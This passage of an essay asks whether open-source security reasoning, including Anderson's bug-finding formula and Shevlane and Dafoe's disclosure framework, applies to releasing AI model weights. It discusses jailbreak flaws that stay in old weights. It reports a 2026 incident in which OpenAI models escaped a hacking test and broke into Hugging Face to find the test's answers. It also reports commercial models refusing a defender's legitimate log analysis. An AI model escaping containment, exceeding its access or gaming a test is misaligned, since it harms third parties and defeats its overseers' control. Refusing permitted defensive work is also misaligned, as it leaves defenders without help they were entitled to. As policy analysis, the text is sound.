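Now suppose the system is closed, and that this makes every bug five times as hard to find. Anderson calls this factor λ (lambda) and cites an estimate of 3 to 5 for mature systems. The attacker's hour is worth only a fifth as much. But the testers' 10,000 hours were also worth only 2,000, so they have left more bugs in the system:

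*E* ≈ (1/λ) × *K* / (*t*/λ) = (1/5) × 10 / 2,000 = 0.1%

The two effects of λ cancel, and the attacker again needs about 1,000 hours.

Anderson allowed that the choice between open and closed can matter. He compared his theorem to one in economics, which shows that every well-behaved type of auction raises the same revenue under ideal conditions. Real auctions raise very different amounts, and the auction theorem helps people see which conditions cause the difference. Anderson's own result assumes that there are enough bugs for statistics to work, that the bugs are independent, that people find them at random, and that someone repairs each one immediately.

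### Repairs that never reach the attacker's copy

Published weights violate the last assumption most clearly. Suppose a model's safeguards have many separate flaws, and Anderson's formula applies to them with *K* still at 10. The developer tests for 1,000 hours and publishes the weights, so an attacker has a 1% chance per hour of finding a way past the safeguards. Outsiders test for 9,000 more hours, and the developer releases a new version that fixes the flaws they found, which lowers the chance to 0.1%. But anyone with a copy of the first version can keep using it, and for that version the chance stays at 1%. If the testers published their findings, an attacker can use them on the first version without searching for flaws.

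Ordinary software has the same problem with old copies, but the people who hold those copies want the repair. A company that runs an unpatched web server is itself at risk, so it will usually install the patch once it knows about the danger. Someone who plans to misuse a model prefers the version with the flaw. Premise O6, that repairs reach the people at risk, therefore holds only for honest users. If outsiders discover that an open-weight model gives bad medical advice, for example, honest users can switch to a better version, so the open-source argument still works for accidents.

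The provider of a closed model can repair its service for everyone at once. In Anderson's model, it also starts with a small advantage if its staff test with full access while attackers have only the service, since the slowdown λ then applies to the attackers but not to the staff. Anderson thought such a lead would soon vanish for commercial software, because tens of thousands of outside testers quickly do far more work than the staff have done.

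The assumption of independent flaws looks doubtful too. For some 20 years, banks protected cash machine PINs with specialised processors, and few outsiders examined their obscure design. According to Anderson, researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, and more attacks soon followed that left the technology largely ineffective. Universal jailbreaks, which work on many different questions, suggest that the flaws in AI safeguards are related as well. If they are, early scrutiny is more valuable than the formula implies, because one discovery can expose many related weaknesses before people depend on the system.

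Even independent flaws favour the attacker when there are very many and each is hard to find. Anderson imagines a system with a million bugs, each taking a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs only one, and can expect to find it after about 1,000 hours. A defender who searches for a million hours will find about 1,000 bugs, so there is a 0.1% chance that the defender has fixed the one the attacker found. Language models accept an enormous variety of requests, so their safeguards may well have the same weakness, though a provider that sees the attack can at least respond to it.

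Some evidence from real software suggests that the effect of disclosure depends heavily on whether defenders can repair the flaw. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared attacks on fully disclosed software flaws with attacks on flaws disclosed only to a limited circle. Full disclosure brought the first attack sooner and spread attacks to more targets. A summary published by the London School of Economics adds that the total number of attacks was about the same, because attacks on fully disclosed flaws also ended sooner. The researchers infer that disclosure led defenders to deploy countermeasures faster. If defenders had no countermeasure to deploy, disclosure would still make attacks start sooner but would not make them end sooner.

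### Does the lesson from software apply to AI research?

Besides repairing a model's safeguards, people can strengthen the systems it might be used to attack. If a model helps criminals attack banks, the banks can improve their own defences, whatever version of the model the criminals have. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask how often such defences are available.

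They started from a 2019 dispute. OpenAI had delayed releasing the weights of its larger GPT-2 models, which wrote fairly convincing text, fearing that people would use them to produce fake news and reviews. It called this an experiment in responsible disclosure, a term from computer security, and its critics drew on the same field. The researchers who built Grover, a model designed to write fake news so that others could study the threat, argued that malicious people could easily build their own models and that security through obscurity doesn't work. Two master's students at Brown University reproduced GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile. One of them pointed out that people who find software flaws often delay publication by only about a month.

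Shevlane and Dafoe thought these arguments sound for software flaws and unproven for AI. They propose to ask the following about any piece of research:

1. Would attackers get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or from one another?
2. Can attackers use what the publication gives them, or do they also need money, skill and equipment?
3. Would defenders have got the knowledge anyway?
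4. How many more people will work on a defence because of the publication?
5. Does an effective defence exist?
6. How hard is it to get that defence to everyone who needs it?

The case for disclosure is strong for software flaws. Attackers can often find them unaided, and a patch usually takes a few weeks, removes the flaw completely, and can reach users automatically over the internet. The case is weaker for physical locks. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the lock systems one building at a time. It is weaker still for nuclear research, because the design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium does not help anyone build better shelters against a nuclear attack.

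Shevlane and Dafoe expected many harms from AI to be hard to patch, as with the locks. Criminals had already used an artificial voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the phone. This worked because people recognise one another by voice, a useful habit that no one can patch. Software that detects artificial speech might help, but companies would have to monitor their calls and put up with false alarms. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in "a significant fraction of cases," and more often than in computer security. Their conclusion excluded the other benefits of open science, which might still outweigh the harm.

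The same test, however, gives different answers for different dangers. Much of the worry about AI in 2026 concerns hacking, which exploits flaws in ordinary software that maintainers can patch. Publishing a model may have the same advantages here as disclosing software flaws, since defenders can use the model to find the flaws that attackers would find with it. An advocate of openness can therefore accept the whole framework and still favour publishing a model that is good at hacking.

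It is harder to tell whether attackers would get the model anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps people who are capable enough to use a thing but not to make it. Published weights suit those who can't afford to train a model, which includes most criminals. Developers often reply that a rival will soon publish something similar. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument because if every researcher reasoned that way, the whole field would publish. They think each researcher should choose the rule they want everyone to follow. That is good advice for a field that can agree on norms, but if a developer knows that foreign competitors will not follow the rule, its own restraint may only delay attackers' access by some months.

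### The Hugging Face investigation

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best recent evidence that withholding can hurt defenders. At least two OpenAI models escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse such work for the test, and at least one had not yet been released.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that its staff first tried to analyse the logs with leading models behind commercial services. This meant submitting large amounts of real attack material, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". The team then ran GLM-5.2, Zhipu's open-weight model, on its own machines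 and finished in hours what would normally take days. The logs contained more than 17,000 events, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026). Running the model locally also kept the attackers' data, and the stolen passwords and keys it referred to, inside the company.

Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure before an incident, SC Media reported. Nvidia made a broader argument when it announced the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July, saying that defenders who cannot inspect, adapt and run advanced AI themselves are held back when speed matters most. Both companies benefit from wider use of open models, but the refusals are still a real problem for defenders.

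The episode only partly supports O7, the premise that publication does more good than harm. It shows a defender gaining from published weights but doesn't measure what attackers gained from the same model. Hugging Face also managed with an existing open-weight model, so the case doesn't show that defenders need the weights of the most dangerous models. The attack didn't come from an open-weight model either. Withholding the weights of OpenAI's models had kept them from the public, but it did not protect against OpenAI's own failure to contain the models.

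Better access control might have solved the problem of refusals, but only for defenders vetted before an attack. According to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which lets defenders use its models' abilities, after the break-in. That was too late to help the investigation. A provider can vet a few hundred companies in advance, but not everyone who might be hacked next week. According to the synopsis of Swire's article, secrecy works best for organisations that can reliably identify their defenders and order them to act, while disclosure works better when there are many independent defenders who can't be reached without also informing attackers. Trusted access also sends the logs to an outside company, which a victim may not want.

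### Biology, where defence is slow

In his reply to the July letter, Amodei argued that where attackers have a strong advantage over defenders, open access seems at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders.

Biological weapons are the clearest case where secrecy helps defenders more than attackers. Suppose a published model helped someone make a dangerous virus. Defenders with the same model might design a vaccine sooner, but they would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to people one at a time. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that some viruses are very difficult to vaccinate against, and that HIV still had no vaccine when they wrote. They accept that publication may be worthwhile where defenders can develop an effective treatment in reasonable time.

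The biological argument depends on the model actually helping an attacker, who also needs materials and laboratory skill, and on the attacker being unable to get that help elsewhere. Both assumptions can be tested. If they hold, the comparison with open-source software fails for biology even if it works for hacking, and a developer might reasonably publish a model that is good at finding software flaws but lacks virology knowledge. The methods described above for removing knowledge before release could be used for this, since virology knowledge is probably easier to remove than hacking ability.

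### Is the lesson changing for software itself?

Everyone in this debate has treated open-source software as a settled case, but AI may change that. Anderson noted that opponents of free software argued more than 20 years ago that hackers could study published code for weaknesses. Its supporters could answer that studying code was slow, skilled work that friendly readers did too. AI systems have made the search much easier. Anthropic's scan of open-source projects found serious flaws far faster than maintainers could patch them, so a maintainer might reasonably wonder whether to stop publishing the code.

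Anderson's formula helps to judge the idea. A project that has been open for years and then closes gets an immediate benefit, because its past testers could read the code and new attackers can't. In the earlier example, with *K* at 10, 10,000 hours of past testing and λ at 5, closing the code would cut an attacker's chance of finding a flaw from 0.1% to 0.02% per hour. But later testers also work more slowly without the code. After *s* more hours of testing, the chances are

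open: *K* / (*t* + *s*)  closed: *K* / (λ*t* + *s*)

and these come together as *s* grows. After a million more hours, which cheap AI testing might supply quickly, the closed system's advantage shrinks from 80% to about 4%. It would shrink further if AI systems became good at analysing programs without their source code, since λ would then be close to 1.

This again assumes that someone fixes flaws as they turn up, and that assumption is weak for volunteer projects. Hiding the code makes serious unpatched flaws harder for attackers to find, so a maintainer with a long backlog has a reasonable case for secrecy. The benefit is greatest for new code, which Anderson thought contained most of the undiscovered bugs. But old versions would remain in circulation, and closing the project would drive away volunteers who might have helped with repairs.

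The alternative is to give maintainers better tools and more help. In *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, the software developer Willison (2026) called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is damaging efforts to secure software. If attackers can search published code for flaws with a powerful model, maintainers need one at least as good, along with people to check and install the repairs. Publishing the weights would give every maintainer the model without an application or approval, but would also give it to attackers. A developer can instead offer the model to maintainers through its own service, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, though this will leave some of them out.
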